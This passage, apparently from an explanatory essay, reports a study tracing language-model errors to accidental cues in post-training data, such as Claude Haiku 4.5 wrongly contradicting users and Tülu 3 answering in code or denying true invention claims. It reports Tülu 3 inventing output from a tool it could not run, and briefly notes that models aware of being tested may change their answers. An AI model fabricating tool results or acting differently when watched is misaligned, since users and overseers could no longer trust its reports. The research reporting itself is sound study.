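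Mistakes are therefore worth interpreting only if the model repeats them when asked again. Even repeated mistakes may be copied falsehoods, and the method works only for questions with a clear correct answer. A model that can tell it is being tested may also adjust its answers, so its errors may not reflect what it knows.

### Rejecting a correct sum

Some repeatable mistakes are informative because they are implausible. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model gave the right sum, so poor arithmetic can't explain the error. Something in the form of the question must have triggered the rejection, much as the leopard-print sofa triggered "big cat" in an image classifier.

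In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant. Developers assemble the data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model may learn to associate that behaviour with an accidental feature of the collection. This is a shortcut like labelling an image "ostrich" because it contains grass, except that the cue triggers a way of responding instead of a label.

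The researchers wrote a program that generates ordinary-looking requests, has another model score the responses for a given fault, and then combines features of the highest-scoring requests into new ones. The search returned 75 cases for each model. Unwarranted contradiction of the user made up 52% of them for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search succeeded, not how often users would meet the fault. When the team reworded the requests and drew 100 new responses to each version, the faults usually still appeared in tens of percent of the responses.

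The training data of Tülu 3, an open model, is public, so Murray and colleagues could look for the causes. The model sometimes answered in code when a request used formal words such as "elucidate". That word occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from one collection of programming exercises. In another test, the researchers added mathematical typesetting commands to problems without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then turned more often to a software tool that it couldn't run, invented the tool's output, and got more answers wrong. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the model was weak at mathematics.

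Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contained about 250 examples that rejected false claims about inventions, such as one responding to a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject true claims in the same form, an error that looks like an ordinary mistake about history when seen on its own. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training new versions. Removing those examples, or adding questions about true inventions with correct answers, made the models reject true claims less often, while they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.
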